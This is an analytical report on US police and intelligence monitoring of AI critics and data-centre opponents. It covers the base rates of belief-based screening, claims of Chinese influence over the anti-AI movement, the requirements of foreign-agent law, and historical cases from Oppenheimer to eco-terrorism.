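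In March the same centre reported on lawful events, including "Tesla Takedown" protests and a "Break Up With Tech Rager" organised by Eject Elbit, a group that opposes investment in the Israeli arms manufacturer Elbit. *Anti-Tech Extremism Worries the Same Federal Government That's Been Fueling Anti-Tech Extremism* (Brown, 2026) quotes WIRED's description of this as monitoring "constitutionally protected events and demonstrations". Several other fusion centres tracked town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres.

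Police often need to know about public events for routine reasons, such as closing a road, but that is a less convincing explanation for an event's appearance in an intelligence report about critics of technology. The Tesla protesters objected to Elon Musk's role in government, and Eject Elbit objects to an arms company. Neither campaign had much to do with AI, let alone the fear that it could end humanity.

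Private firms supply some of the material. SITE Intelligence, which monitors extremists online, told fusion centres that conversations in a "neo-Luddite" Discord server had turned violent, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Over 1,000 leaked government pages show the FBI and DHS have a*. One user had reportedly called for violence against technology executives and power plants. A call to attack people deserves police attention, but one user's post is not evidence about everyone else on the server.

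### Two more bulletins

On 1 June 2026, six days after WIRED's article, The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) disclosed a bulletin by the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department. Its analysts wrote that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres in the region, but admitted to "a lack of specific information on plans" for any attack near Philadelphia.

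The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026) that the bulletin appears to date from 4 December 2025, but could not independently verify it. The part about data centres is about three pages long. The analysts had "medium confidence" in their assessment and cited news articles, a journal article and DHS reports based on public sources.

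Much of the analysts' evidence was online talk. A post on a local anti-capitalist blog, titled "Butlerian Jihad Against AI", urged readers to "smash the screens" but did not name a target. A meme on a local Facebook account said its author felt "morally obligated to sabotage AI data center infrastructure", and commenters discussed a proposed Amazon site near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target". The analysts also cited a DHS report on an image board where users discussed attacking data centres with magnets, explosives or an electromagnetic pulse.

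The Berwick discussion is the most worrying of these because it named a place. The Intercept found other versions of the meme that were unrelated to any particular data centre, so we can infer little about a person from the fact that they shared it. The analysts also mentioned online discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept that this looked like an effort to "hype up the threat where there may be no threat at all".

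The bulletin's list of warning signs is the clearest published example of analysts mixing lawful opposition with crime. It includes small acts of vandalism alongside "more disruptive First Amendment activity", online calls for boycotts or protests, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills resulting from AI data centers".

An officer who reads a list containing both vandalism and complaints about electricity bills gets little help in telling them apart. The analysts may have meant only that these things show local tension rising, but the complaints come from people, and the police can watch those people.

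The department did not withdraw or correct the bulletin when it became public. Its spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, declined to discuss the document with The Philadelphia Inquirer or to say whether the monitoring continued. He said such assessments are meant "to provide situational awareness" and do not characterise lawful activity or protected speech as criminal. The Intercept added his statement to its article after publication.

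The US Capitol Police had been more careful in April, when their Intelligence Services Bureau circulated a note about attacks "likely linked to grievances concerning data centers". The bureau said the Capitol Police were not investigating any such threat to a member of Congress. It quoted social media posts in which people approved of violence against politicians, but noted that these were not actionable threats.

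Telling officers that the danger to Congress is so far hypothetical is good practice, though Klippenstein treats the lack of a threat as an embarrassment for the bureau. His criticism of the note's contents is stronger, since the analysts spent a full page on threats to Sam Altman, whom the Capitol Police do not protect, and sent the note to police organisations and fusion centres across the country.

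The note also explains why Americans oppose data centres. The reasons Klippenstein quotes are government spying, environmental damage, energy costs and lost jobs, and they do not include fear that AI could kill everyone.

### How worry about AI gets mixed up with extremism

Analysts can blur the difference between concern and extremism in at least four ways, and the published evidence for them varies.

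One way is to treat a premise that attackers share with peaceful people as a warning sign. A man who firebombs a house because he expects AI to cause human extinction shares a premise with many AI researchers, and an analyst who has just read his writings may start looking for that premise elsewhere. Analysts did this with complaints about data centres in the Philadelphia bulletin, which lists criticism of utility bills as an indicator. The only evidence that American police treat fear of extinction the same way is the second-hand account of "paranoid views", so that conclusion is an inference.

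Analysts can also describe a continuum from worry to violence. The New York bureau did something similar when it wrote that protests may "devolve" into violence, but that sentence supports a continuum that begins with protest, not belief.

Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who expect an apocalypse may tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. She compares this with the Islamic State, which used an apocalyptic vision to justify its brutality. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed that "we are living in the end times".

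That poll makes her case harder to argue, because nearly all those people live peacefully. Apocalyptic belief may contribute to violence in a few people, as Abrams argues, and still be almost useless for identifying them. She wants the leaders of AI companies, whom she holds partly responsible for the apocalyptic tone, to be open about risks and stick to facts. That recommendation is sensible and does not involve surveillance.

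The third way is to put unlike ideologies into one category. Mauro Lubrano's book links several anti-technology movements but keeps them distinct. An invitation to one of his lectures circulated among fusion centres, so some analysts knew of his work. According to Tom's Hardware, the authorities seem to have gone further and grouped together various ideologies, concerns and even social media trolling.

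Some of that impression may come from WIRED's article, which gathers documents from many offices and may lead a reader to see a category that no single office created. The Philadelphia bulletin is better evidence, because one fusion centre discussed white supremacists, anarchists, "nihilistic" extremists and local opposition to data centres in the same few pages.

Lubrano himself objects to using the category loosely. According to Attack of the Fanboy, he told WIRED that anti-technology violence is unacceptable but "should not be used as an excuse to securitize AI and emerging technologies". He worried that this would silence critics of how the technology is developing.

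Finally, police analysts who use a word such as "paranoid" are judging a belief when they should be describing conduct. The word implies that the fear is irrational, and perhaps a symptom of illness. Analysts have no special knowledge of whether advanced AI could escape human control, and many specialists take the possibility seriously. An officer who reads that the fear is paranoid may treat a calm argument for an AI treaty as a sign of instability.

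The word might be accurate for some of what LaSota's followers believed, since people can add delusions to a reasonable worry. The analyst could then name the delusion or, better, say what the person did. Another officer can check claims such as "threatened an engineer" or "bought petrol and collected addresses". If the bureau used the word as Attack of the Fanboy reports, the passage supports this objection, but it doesn't show that the bureau thinks everyone who fears AI is paranoid.

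### The case for the analysts

The analysts' best defence is that violence had already occurred and that forecasting further violence is part of their job. Pendley planned his attack years before most Americans had used a chatbot. By the time WIRED published its article, someone had shot at a councillor's house in Indianapolis and a man had been charged with trying to kill Altman. If the police had written nothing and the next attacker had killed someone, a public inquiry would have asked why they ignored the signs.

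The Philadelphia analysts wrote four months before the April attacks, and part of their evidence looks stronger in hindsight. The Intercept made light of their concern over a reference to *Dune*, but Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Altman's home, had called himself "butlerian_jihadist" on Instagram. However, many people make the same joke, and nothing reported about Moreno-Gama connects him with Philadelphia's anarchists. The analysts also expected attacks on data centres, while the April attackers targeted people's homes.

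Brown, a libertarian journalist who strongly opposes the new category, accepts that it is "not absurd" to worry about vandalism or violence. But she thinks politicians of both parties encouraged hostility to technology for years by blaming tech companies for everything from teenage suicide to election results. In her view, the government is now worried about anger it helped create. She may be right, but the police still have to protect people from anyone who acts on that anger.

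Police can also legitimately use beliefs to decide whom to protect. An attacker who fears extinction is more likely to target the head of an AI company, while someone angry about water use may target a local politician who voted for a data centre. A department that understands these motives can warn and guard likely targets without collecting the names of everyone who shares those motives.

Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, doubts that agencies will show such restraint. He told WIRED that they have long treated protest, or "simply having strong opinions", as a precursor to violence. He also argues that the vague standards for suspicious activity reports let officers see what they want to see. A new label could make this worse by giving officers something specific to look for.

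### Why fear of AI is a poor way to find attackers

Attackers are very rare, which is a problem for searches based on belief, just as it is for reports of people photographing buildings. In a 2024 YouGov poll, cited by New Humanist, 39% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, which is about 104 million of the roughly 267 million adults in the United States. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of them would turn violent. If the police called someone a future attacker based only on this worry, they would have about a one in a million chance of being right.

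Now suppose the police had a screening method, perhaps a program that reads social media posts, which caught all 100 attackers and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. The number of false alarms for each attacker it found would be:

**false alarms per true case = f × (N − v) ÷ (s × v)**

Here *N* is the number of people who share the worry, *v* is the number who would turn violent, *s* is the share of violent people the method catches, and *f* is the share of peaceful people it wrongly flags. With the figures above:

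0.01 × (104,000,000 − 100) ÷ (1 × 100) ≈ 10,400

Even with a method that caught every attacker, the police would have to investigate more than a million peaceful people to find 100 attackers. No real method would be that accurate.

The poll figure is two years old, and "concerned" can describe anything from a passing thought to a conviction. More recent polls used different questions, but they help show how much the result depends on the size of the group. SOFX cites an NBC News survey in which 46% of registered voters had a negative view of AI. A Gallup poll in 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. The table applies these percentages to all adults, adds an invented case in which only one adult in 20 has a strong fear of extinction, and keeps the other assumptions the same.

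| View | Share of adults | People | False alarms per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fear of extinction (invented) | 5% | 13 million | 1,300 |
| Concern that AI might end humanity | 39% | 104 million | 10,400 |
| Negative view of AI | 46% | 123 million | 12,300 |
| Opposition to a local AI data centre | 70% | 187 million | 18,700 |

A better poll would change the number of false alarms, but not the conclusion. The number of attackers matters too. If 1,000 of the 104 million people would turn violent, there would be about 1,040 false alarms for each attacker. That is ten times better but still unworkable for a police department. The known cases suggest the true number of attackers is far below 1,000.

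An analyst can reply that investigators combine indicators rather than rely on a belief alone, and that this can greatly reduce false alarms. If three indicators each caught every attacker and wrongly flagged 1% of peaceful people, and their false alarms were independent, all three would flag only about 104 peaceful people. That would be roughly one false alarm for each attacker, which is excellent for such a rare crime.

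This works only if the indicators are independent, and those in the Philadelphia bulletin are probably not. Someone who complains about data centres online is also more likely to join a boycott or attend a protest. Counting all three adds little to counting one, because they are signs of the same lawful opposition. A threat against a named person or an attempt to buy explosives is much more informative to the police, because few peaceful critics do either.

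Even in a good combination of indicators, the belief that AI might end humanity adds little, because police can infer less about any one person from a belief as it becomes more widespread. Suppose every future attacker held this belief. If 39% of the whole population holds it too, learning that someone believes it multiplies the chance that they are an attacker by at most 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. A chance of one in ten million would rise to less than one in three million.

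Police can learn more from a narrower belief, such as the belief that killing an AI executive is justified. Very few people believe this, so learning that someone does is much more informative than learning that they fear extinction. But this is a belief about violence, and police could look for it without asking what anyone thinks of AI.

### How agencies abroad classify similar violence

Anti-technology attacks have also occurred outside the United States, including arson against mobile phone masts in Britain and the Netherlands in 2020, when a false theory linked 5G to the coronavirus. Agencies there have generally classed such violence under broader categories. In its annual report, Europol, the European Union's police agency, has long sorted terrorism into jihadist, right-wing, left-wing and anarchist, ethno-nationalist and separatist, and other kinds. Germany's domestic intelligence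 service treats the Vulkangruppe, the group behind the Tesla sabotage, as left-wing extremists.

British officials use the heading "left, anarchist and single-issue terrorism". The Dutch authorities use "anti-institutional extremism" for hostility based on the belief that a malicious elite controls society. Since 2021 Australia's security service has used "ideologically motivated violent extremism" for a range of non-religious causes, including campaigns on a specific issue.

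None of these headings mentions technology or belief in AI risk. But an agency can discuss anti-technology violence in a broader chapter, as Germany does with the Vulkangruppe, so the headings reflect how officials organise the subject more than how worried they are about it.

Broad headings may not protect peaceful critics of AI any better. "Single-issue" could cover a campaigner for an AI treaty if officials forgot that the heading is for terrorism. Someone who says that a few companies are deciding for all of humanity could sound "anti-institutional" to a careless analyst. But a heading that does not mention technology at least gives officers no reason to start with people's opinions about AI, and an agency can file a firebombing under it just as easily.

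## The claim that foreign powers direct opposition to AI

In 2026 some American politicians claimed that China pays for or directs the opposition to AI. This accusation makes critics a matter for counterintelligence, the work of finding foreign governments' spies and secret agents. A peaceful critic can reply that a label such as "anti-tech violent extremism" doesn't apply, because it refers to violence. But counterintelligence investigators look for a hidden relationship with a foreign government, and they may do so even if a critic has only spoken at council meetings.

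### From a think-tank report to the president

The main source of the accusation is *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency think tank, published on 18 May 2026. The report's author, Sam Lyman, worked for Riot Platforms, a digital-asset and AI infrastructure company, and later wrote speeches for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

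Lyman describes three channels of foreign influence. Chinese and Russian state media run stories about data centres and electricity bills. Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai, funds a network of left-wing American non-profits. European billionaires, chiefly the Swiss Hansjörg Wyss and the British Alan Parker, support American campaign groups through their foundations. Lyman argues that all three push towards a national moratorium on new data centres, but he leaves it to investigators to determine whether they "formally coordinate".

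Lyman begins with a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted on 29 April. Two of the four panellists, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, came from China. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue is a Tsinghua University professor who also advises China's State Council. Lyman calls the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign".

In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum similarly told an audience that opposition to data centres was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television personality with a stake in a huge data centre planned for Utah, said his staff had found two Chinese-backed "cells" in the state. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *From the Trump administration to Kevin O'Leary, there's a new narrative* that neither man offered concrete evidence.

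On 4 June three Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led by its chairman Brett Guthrie, asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing. Their letter cited "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns", according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. The three relied partly on Lyman's report. But the reports they cited do not establish direct coordination between any foreign government and an American campaign, as Portuondo (2026) points out in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*.

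Reporters asked Trump the same day whether he worried that China was funding the opposition. "No, I'm not worried about it," he said, adding that the two countries "do things" to each other. The Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026) treats this as a denial, but Trump dismissed the concern without saying whether the claim was true.

Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Justice Department on 10 June that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy and natural resources, but that foreign adversaries are exploiting them (Cotton, 2026). He cited the Sanders panel, complained that the department had charged nobody in Singham's network as a foreign agent, and asked for a full investigation. In July, six House members went further, asking in a letter whether "any organizations" engaged in advocacy about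 AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents (Gooden, 2026).

Trump had changed his tone by 31 August, when he wrote that communities without data centres would end up "backwards and poor" and that "China could not be happier" with the movement against the centres, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don't build data centers will be 'backwards'* (2026). Taken literally, the remark about China means only that China benefits. Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, had made the same point about a moratorium without accusing anyone of working for Beijing.

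Trump's mid-September posts were much harsher. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes a 14 September post in which he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, said only China was happy about it, and warned "Traitors" to beware. In another, he wrote that people who say "AI is going to destroy the World" and that data centres are bad for neighbourhoods are "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". On 19 September he said the government would use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for "BAD".

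The post about destroying the world matters most for AI researchers. The earlier letters were mainly about data centres, but the post's description could cover Geoffrey Hinton and anyone else who warns of extinction. Read literally, it covers only people who hold both opinions, and most worried experts say extinction is possible, not certain. An official who took the post as guidance might not make either distinction.

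In the Copenhagen School's terms, Trump made a securitising move in defence of America's lead in AI and named domestic critics as the threat. The move's success depends on what officials did next. Judging whether it was justified requires evidence on three separate claims: that foreign accounts amplify criticism of AI, that foreign money supports some of the groups involved, and that foreign direction explains the movement.

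### Foreign accounts that amplify the criticism

The best evidence of secret Chinese activity comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which appeared on the same day as Cotton's letter. The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Users of the first group posed as Americans and asked for comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts that appeared to be fake then posted these on X beside links to real news stories. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

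The second group produced attacks on American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected it to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

Most of the posts received little or no response. OpenAI put the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Category One covers activity that stays on a single platform and reaches no wider audience. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already," according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*.

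OpenAI's finding that the campaign failed is fairly credible, because the company depends on data centres and would benefit if the public believed that foreign powers controlled the opposition to them. But its investigators mainly see what people do with OpenAI's own models. The company notes that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese models, which operators can run on their own computers. OpenAI may therefore have missed other campaigns.

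Darren Linvill, co-lead of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, which monitors social media more widely for foreign influence campaigns, also said, "We haven't found much." He said China's bots were not posting much about data centres. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but saw no need for them because real people were already making the argument.

The analytics company Graphika tracked opposition to data centres on several platforms for a year and found that Americans led the conversation. It noted two exceptions, according to WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that posted AI-generated pictures attacking data centres and may exist only to earn money.

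Industry groups have their own list of foreign posts. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* describes "Indiana Life", a Facebook account in Bangladesh with 44,000 followers that repeatedly warns Indiana about data centres. The groups admit they can't say how many such posts come from China or its proxies. A foreign location is also poor evidence of government involvement, because people abroad can profit from Americans' anger without any political purpose.

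The Chinese government campaigns openly against American data centres. Lyman cites an October 2025 video in which the state broadcaster CGTN blames data centres for a jump in energy prices, and similar articles in *China Daily* and *Global Times*. Beijing subsidises up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres. That contrast gives China a motive for the criticism, but American newspapers have also published many stories about the same energy prices. Linvill adds that Chinese state media seem much keener to promote China's data centres than to criticise America's.

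China-linked operators have attacked foreign industries before. In 2022 a network of fake accounts attacked Lynas, an Australian rare-earths company planning a plant in Texas, and later two North American competitors. Intelligence agencies can reasonably watch for the same tactics against AI companies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues in The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America's tech debates* that the Communist Party exploits an open society to divide Americans. The OpenAI case is evidence that China-linked operators tried to do this, but not that they succeeded.

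### Foreign money that supports some groups

Singham's funding is well documented. Lyman cites a Fox News review that found Singham had channelled about $278 million into six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023. A 2023 *New York Times* investigation found that groups in his network supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war organisation that his wife co-founded. According to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*, the *Times* also reported that Singham-linked groups denied evidence of forced labour in Xinjiang.

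Some of these groups do oppose data centres. CodePink criticised two Meta projects by name in a January 2026 article, and Fox News reported that it posted a video against O'Leary's Utah project in May. But much of what Lyman calls five years of content against American AI is about export controls on computer chips, which few people at a council meeting about water are likely to have in mind. CodePink's January article also appeared a month after more than 230 organisations signed a letter demanding a national moratorium.

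The claim that Beijing supplies Singham's money is much weaker, and people stated it with more certainty as they repeated it. In a case against NewsClick, an Indian news outlet in Singham's network, Delhi police accused the Chinese government of being the "ultimate paymaster". Lyman first attributes this correctly to a police charge sheet, but in his conclusion he says the payments were "judicially identified" as Chinese. Cotton then told the Justice Department that "various investigations have found" the Chinese government to be the paymaster of the whole network, which includes American charities.

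Singham's money could come from another source. The People's Forum, one of the non-profits he funds, says he sold his company and gave away most of his wealth. The group has an interest in saying so, but bank records could show whether this is true.

The $2 billion in the letters and headlines is an estimate of what six charities with foreign ties have given to American advocacy groups on many subjects, and it has little to do with China. Lyman cites a separate American Energy Institute estimate that 12 groups opposing data centres received $39 million from foreign donors, mainly Swiss, British and Danish. To connect Parker's Oak Foundation to Beijing, Lyman points to its grants for reducing the carbon emissions of China's foreign construction programme, which is very different from funding protests in Virginia.

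Lyman's clearest example of European money is a 2024 grant of $1,255,000 from the Wyss Foundation to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform, which signed the moratorium letter in December 2025. The grant shows that the foundation supported a signatory. To show that it bought the signature, Lyman would need evidence of what the grant was for or what the foundation asked the group to do.

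Voters can reasonably want to know who pays for political campaigns, so Lyman's proposal that non-profits disclose foreign funding deserves consideration. Any such rule should also apply to groups that support data centres.

### Whether foreign direction explains the movement

None of the reports or letters cites instructions, contracts or payments for particular protests, which investigators should be able to find if China directed the movement. The people O'Leary accused seem unlikely agents. Alliance for a Better Utah reported revenue of about $200,000 in its tax filings for 2024, much the same as in the previous decade, which doesn't fit his claim that millions of dollars came from the Communist Party. Elevate Strategies, the other organisation he named, said nobody paid it to produce content about the project.

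Other groups have denied the accusations too. Food & Water Watch, which leads the campaign for a moratorium, called the House letter's claims "disingenuous attacks" and attributed the opposition to energy bills, water use and pollution. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA told Axios that companies talk about "outside agitators" when they want to avoid legitimate criticism. These denials prove little without records like the Utah tax filings, because anyone secretly working for China would also deny it.

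The opposition is also broad. In the Gallup poll that found seven in ten Americans against local data centres, about 63% of Republicans were opposed, and they seem an unlikely audience for Singham's Marxist non-profits. Lyman himself cites a fall in support for new data centres in Virginia from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026. Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, so its residents can judge them without relying on CGTN.

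Polls don't show where people got their opinions, so they can't rule out a successful propaganda campaign. But a campaign large enough to persuade most of the country should be easy to detect, and the researchers looking for one found only posts that almost nobody read. Ben Green of the University of Michigan adds that a government able to change American opinion this much would probably use that power on something more important than data centres.

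The evidence that foreign powers direct fears of an AI catastrophe is even weaker. The fake accounts OpenAI found wrote about bills and tariffs, and its report describes none that warned of extinction. The 2023 extinction statement, whose signatories included the heads of American AI companies, came three years before the Sanders panel. Chinese scientists have also warned about AI in their own country, which does not fit well with a campaign to slow down only the United States.

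On the panel, Xue called the AI race an "inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation. He made this argument openly, as an invited guest. An American could discount his view because he advises the Chinese government, but that position is public. Lyman accepts that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate over safety, and officials will find that harder if they treat meetings with Chinese experts as evidence of subversion.

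### What the foreign-agent laws require

Two federal laws, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) and section 951 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, deal with people who secretly work for foreign powers. Neither forbids working for a foreign power. According to the Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, FARA's purpose is to let the public know the source of attempts to influence American opinion, policy and laws.

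| | FARA | Section 951 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the agent acts for | A foreign government, party, company, organisation or individual | A foreign government or official |
| What the agent does | Political or publicity work, or raising and distributing money | Usually spying, gathering information or obtaining technology |
| What the law requires | Registering and publishing details of the work | Notifying the attorney general first |
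| Maximum prison term | Five years | Ten years |

Both laws require a relationship between the agent and the foreign power. Under FARA, an agent acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal, as WilmerHale's lawyers explain on Mondaq. Section 951 applies to someone who agrees to work under a foreign government's direction or control. A person who reads a *China Daily* article about electricity prices, agrees with it and joins a protest has no such relationship, even if the Chinese government welcomes the protest. If agreement were enough, any American who held the same opinion as a foreign government could be its agent.

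"Request" is the loosest word in FARA. If a Chinese official asks a particular American group to organise a protest, that is a request, and the group may have to register if it complies. It is hard to see how a television programme for the general public could count as a request to each viewer.

In one case of foreign direction, Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty in May 2026 to acting as an illegal agent of China under section 951. Before her election, she had worked on a news website for Chinese Americans, where she published articles at the direction of Chinese officials, including some that disputed reports of abuses against Uyghurs. Prosecutors could cite the officials' instructions as well as the opinions she published. But direction can be hard to prove. The trial of Linda Sun, a former New York State official accused of acting for China, ended with a hung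 jury in December 2025.

Funding alone does not make a group a foreign agent either, but it can be important. FARA also covers people who act at the request of an intermediary whose activities a foreign principal largely finances. If Beijing does pay Singham, American groups that act at his request could therefore be foreign agents. He might also count as a foreign principal, because the law's exception for American citizens covers only those who make their home in the United States. In either case, prosecutors would need evidence that he asked for the work, since a donor may simply support people who already agree with him.

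The FRONT Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require certain tax-exempt groups to register if they received money from a "foreign country of concern", according to *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*. The rule would presumably not cover Swiss or British donations, so it would not apply to most of the money Lyman describes.

### The Justice Department's notice

On 16 September, two days after Trump's "SICK conspiracy" post, the Justice Department published a reminder about both laws. The Ritz Herald quotes the department as saying that people must register when they act "at the direction or control of a foreign government or foreign principal". Those who don't can face civil or criminal penalties. Taking part in a demonstration can count if someone does so as a foreign power's agent to promote its propaganda or other goals. The notice mentions a maximum of five years in prison, which is the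 limit under FARA but half the limit under section 951.

The department promised that it "will not take action to inhibit anyone's constitutionally protected right to free speech". It also said nobody's political associations, activities or beliefs would illegitimately influence its decisions. Anyone unsure whether they must register can ask for an official opinion. The notice doesn't name any protest about AI or create a new crime.

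Klippenstein's article gives a more alarming impression. He writes that anyone furthering a foreign power's "goals" in a public activity must notify the government or risk prosecution. This omits the most important part of both laws, the condition that the person acts as an agent. Without that condition, the notice would threaten millions of people who dislike data centres.

His suspicion about the timing is still reasonable. Members of Congress had spent the summer asking the department to use FARA against AI's critics, and Trump had just called those critics traitors. The department chose to mention demonstrations, and it said the laws help stop foreign governments that "suborn sedition", according to a passage quoted by a law firm on Mondaq. But two days is a short time to draft such a notice, and nobody has published evidence that Trump's post prompted it.

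### Enforcement before and after the notice

In a February 2025 memo, the department had limited criminal charges under the two laws to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to Saul Ewing's *2025 FARA Report* (2026). But seven months later, Trump's memorandum on political violence, NSPM-7, gave higher priority to FARA cases involving non-governmental organisations and Americans living abroad, a description that closely fits Singham.

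The department has also been rewriting FARA's regulations. In August 2026 it said it was considering a final rule that would widen exemptions companies and law firms commonly use, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). A small campaign group might gain little from those exemptions, depending on their final wording.

Foreign-agent charges announced since the notice have involved alleged spying. In November a grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian accused of surveilling a Silicon Valley technology and defence company, according to the Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026). STL.News' *Foreign Agent Indictment Filed Against Chinese Citizen* (2026) reports that on 1 December the department announced charges against Di Jin, whom it accuses of gathering information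 from current and former officials for Chinese intelligence. Neither indictment concerns protest or criticism of AI, and no court has decided whether either defendant is guilty.

Singham had attracted official suspicion well before the argument about data centres. In June 2025 the House Oversight Committee (2025) asked for a briefing on whether groups he funds were acting for Beijing. The committee mentioned Los Angeles in its letter but did not include AI in its request. Lyman and Cotton added AI to a case congressional investigators had already opened.

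A year later, a federal grand jury in Manhattan subpoenaed financial records connected with Singham, according to Schaper's *American Socialists' Billionaire Sugar Daddy Is Under DOJ Investigation*. *Congress backs Justice Dept. probe into alleged financial crimes of Shanghai-based businessman* (2026), an article on Senator Banks's website, lists the suspected crimes as wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors had announced no charges by about the end of June, according to ADN Cuba's *DOJ Reportedly Investigating Neville Roy Singham's Funding Network*.

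The subpoenas may eventually show where Singham's money came from, which would help settle the dispute over Beijing's role. Jay Clayton led the investigation as US attorney in Manhattan before Trump chose him in October to head the new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton would already know the Singham case well if the force began to investigate AI's critics.

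## Earlier cases in which scientists and protest movements were treated as security threats

Critics of a powerful technology were accused of serving a foreign government long before the argument about data centres. In 1954 the US government revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Officials have since labelled campaigners for animals, the climate, racial justice and Palestinians as security threats. Most of these cases began with a real danger, and people disagreed about who else should count as a threat.

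### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

American officials had good reason to worry about spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed in 1950 to giving the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer had relatives and friends who had been Communists, and in 1943 he told security officers a false story about an attempt to obtain secrets for the Soviets.

In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee chaired by Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against rushing to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present agreed. They doubted that the existing design would work, and most of them wrote that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide. President Truman overruled them three months later.

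In late 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, told the FBI that J. Robert Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission then sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned his Communist associations, but the commission also used advice the government had asked him for as evidence against him. The letter said he had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral and technical grounds, continued to oppose it after Truman decided to pursue it, and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

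A three-man board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed the majority. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the decision by four votes to one, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. Its majority opinion relied on his character and associations, not the bomb, so his opposition to the weapon does not fully explain why he lost his clearance.

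The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, who could not see the secret files that the commission's lawyer used. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the process had been unfair and had broken the commission's own rules.

### "Eco-terrorism" in the United States

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) and Animal Liberation Front were loose networks whose members burned, vandalised and sabotaged businesses. In 1998 ELF members set fires at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, causing about $12 million in damage. A separate campaign, Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), tried to shut down an animal-testing company by pressuring its staff and business partners.

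In May 2005, a senior FBI counterterrorism official told a Senate committee that animal rights and environmental extremists had claimed more than 1,200 criminal incidents since 1990 (Lewis, 2005, *Congressional Testimony*). Lewis said the bureau had over 150 open investigations in 35 offices. He conceded that most of these extremists had avoided violence against people, but saw "troubling signs" that this was changing.

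Lewis's prepared text called the movements "one of today's most serious domestic terrorism threats". JURIST's *FBI* (2005) reported that he ranked them the top domestic threat. The Independent's *Eco-militants are greatest terrorist threat, warns FBI* reported that he told senators the militants were "way out in front" in economic damage and that nothing else in recent years had led to as many violent crimes and terrorist acts. Police1 reported that the FBI had compared them with right-wing extremists, the Ku Klux Klan and anti-abortion groups.

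That ranking makes some sense as a measure of recent crimes and their cost. But someone who hears "top terrorism threat" is likely to think of deaths, and a ranking by deaths would look very different, since the Oklahoma City bombers, who hated the federal government, had killed 168 people ten years earlier.

Lewis also said that the police should concern themselves only with people who use force or commit crimes. Some Democrats on the committee still warned against giving every environmental and animal rights organisation the same label. The chairman, James Inhofe, asked who funded the groups, and members of Congress asked the same about opponents of data centres 21 years later.

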